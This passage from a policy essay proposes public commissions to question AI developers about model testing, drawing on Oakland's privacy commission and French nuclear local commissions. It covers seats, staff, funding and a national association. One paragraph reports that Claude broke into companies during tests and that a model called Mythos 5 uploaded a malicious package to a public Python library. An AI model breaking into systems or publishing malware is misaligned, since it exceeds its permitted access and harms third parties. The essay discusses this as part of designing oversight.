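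The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor. Two were vacant. No seat is reserved for a group the cameras might affect more than others, such as immigrants.

The hardest test for Oakland's privacy commission came in 2025, when the police wanted to expand their network of Flock Safety number-plate cameras and connect private cameras to it. The commission voted 4–2 against the new policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*, amid reports that police in other states had searched Flock data for immigration purposes. In November two commissioners resigned in frustration, and one of them sued the police. A council committee then split 2–2 on the contract, worth about $2 million, according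 to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*.

On 16 December the full council approved the contract by seven votes to one, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Under the conditions it added, the police may not share the data with immigration authorities, two officials must approve any new sharing, and independent auditors must check the system every quarter, according to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*. The commission probably deserves some credit for these conditions, which met part of the objection, but hundreds of protesters and a lawsuit added pressure in the same direction.

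The police discovered the most serious misuse without the commission's help, when they audited their own records and found that a regional intelligence centre had let another organisation search the camera data. The centre had made 374 searches in just over a year, 226 of them connected with the federal firearms agency, and some of the third party's searches broke state law. The police withdrew the centre's access in November 2025. The commission discussed the case in July 2026 and asked for more detail in the next annual report, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026). Operators and the regulator, rather than the local commissions, also found the worst faults in France.

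The commission is also short of members. It had six in September 2026 and needs five for a quorum, so two absences would stop a meeting.

Most of its work is calmer. In April 2026, for example, it backed a police report on a tool that shows communications data but not their content, after finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were protected. But its influence depends on the city being the customer. It questions the police who use the cameras, and the council can refuse to buy them. No council votes before a developer releases a model, so an AI commission would have to advise on some other decision, such as a safety threshold or a public purchase.

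### Neighbours, home towns and people affected

Nobody seems to have set out whom an AI commission should represent, so the three options in the table are inferences from the form of the French commissions.

| Basis of the commission | Who would appoint members | Who would pay | Who would be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre | The town or county around it | The same authority, probably from the data centre's taxes | Nearly all the model's users, and anyone harmed by its tests |
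| A developer's home region | The city or state | The city or state | Users and victims elsewhere |
| A group exposed to AI | Organisations that represent the group, with a public body confirming their choices | A national or state budget | People with no organisation, and people who do not know that AI affects them |

People who live near a data centre have good reasons to want a commission, because the centre uses a great deal of power, may use a lot of water, and can be noisy. But its staff could tell them little about how a model behaves. Developers rent much of their computing, so the company that runs the building may know nothing about the tests on its machines. The discussion would probably turn to nuisances that people can hear and smell, as it did at the chemical plants, or to local benefits, as at Cernavoda. A commission could do useful work on these subjects, provided nobody presented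 it as oversight of AI evaluation.

A commission in the developer's home region would at least be near the people it needs to question. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so one commission there could question two leading developers, and the city's elected officials could appoint its members.

These officials would share the French mayors' conflict of interest but not their fear of an accident. San Francisco gains jobs and revenue from its AI companies, but its residents face no more danger from a model than people in Lyon do. Many of the commission's members would also know people who work for the developers, a problem METR already has. A company that found the commission tiresome could also move its headquarters, which EDF cannot do with a reactor.

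People exposed to a use of AI have a much better reason to ask about testing. A patients' association could ask whether anyone had tried a medical model on questions from people over eighty, or from people who describe their symptoms in a second language. A union could ask what a company had tested before it let software rank its members' work. But neither would represent everyone affected. Job applicants rejected by screening software, for example, may never become employees, so no union at the company would represent them.

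The companies that Claude broke into during tests would make unusually good members. Like the union delegates on a French commission, they understand the technology and have something to lose. They would be hard to find, since the two that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins. If seats went only to known victims, developers would in effect choose the members by deciding whom to notify. It would be safer to give permanent seats to organisations that run widely shared systems, such as the public library of Python software where Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, and to invite each new victim to the next meeting.

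### Seats, staff and money

A commission based on exposed groups might have 24 members, six from each of four categories: elected officials, organisations of patients and workers, operators of shared computer systems, and residents chosen by lot. The lottery would bring in people whom no organisation represents, though their knowledge would be lost when their terms ended. If a quarter of the members could call a meeting, as in France, any one category could do so alone. The commission would hire experts for particular studies but would not give them seats.

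A regulator would be the easiest host, but a poor one. It would lend staff and take them back when it got busy, as the inspectorate did in Lyon, and the commission should be questioning the regulator too. A legislature is more like the departmental council. It is elected, has its own budget, and neither builds nor approves models. California's legislature could host a state commission, and the European Parliament could host one for the European Union. To reduce the risk of partisan quarrels, the organisations should choose their own representatives, rather than leaving the choice to legislators. Oakland's empty seats suggest that a seat left vacant for two months should go to the next person on a reserve list.

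The law that creates the commission should also set its income, because the French commissions are still waiting for their promised share of the nuclear tax. An office the size of the one in Provence, plus a yearly review of each of the five leading American developers, would cost very roughly $700,000 a year. A small levy on developers could pay for this if the money went through the public budget, so that no company could withhold its share after a critical report.

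### A national association

In 2000 the presidents of the local commissions founded their own association, ANCCLI, to gain independence, 23 years after the first commission. Until then they had met once a year at a conference that the government's nuclear safety officials organised, and ordinary members had no part in it. ANCCLI hired staff whom the commissions could call on, and set up working groups that follow one subject, such as waste or accidents, for years. In 2010 it started a club for the commissions' officers, who felt isolated and kept asking the same questions. Only 23 of the 37 commissions belonged to ANCCLI that year, but by 2018 all 35 then in existence did, according to ASN.

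AI commissions would duplicate one another's questions even more, because developers release the same model to hospitals in Ohio and offices in Lyon. So there is a good case for starting with a national body. It could send each developer one list of questions, pay for one set of experts and keep the register of replies.

A national commission would lack the local knowledge that led the Gravelines commission to think of the harbour. It could gain some of that knowledge by setting up a temporary panel of the people concerned for each serious incident or new use. Rouen's volunteers, who helped to design their own body after a fire, are a better model for this than the French decree. A panel on diagnostic software, for instance, might include the hospital's patients, nurses and computer staff, and dissolve after reporting.

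Towns with data centres may also want an association of their own. ECA, an American alliance of communities around nuclear sites, works with similar groups in Europe and Canada to get regulators and the industry to support host communities. An equivalent for data centres could bargain over electricity and water. The association should stay separate from a body that questions developers about their tests, because its members would want the investment to continue.

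Most people who use American models live abroad, so even a national body would leave them out. French commissions near a border include members from the neighbouring states, and the one at Cattenom, near Luxembourg and Germany, has worked across the border to prepare for the aftermath of an accident. An American commission could similarly reserve a few seats for countries that have no leading developer to question at home.
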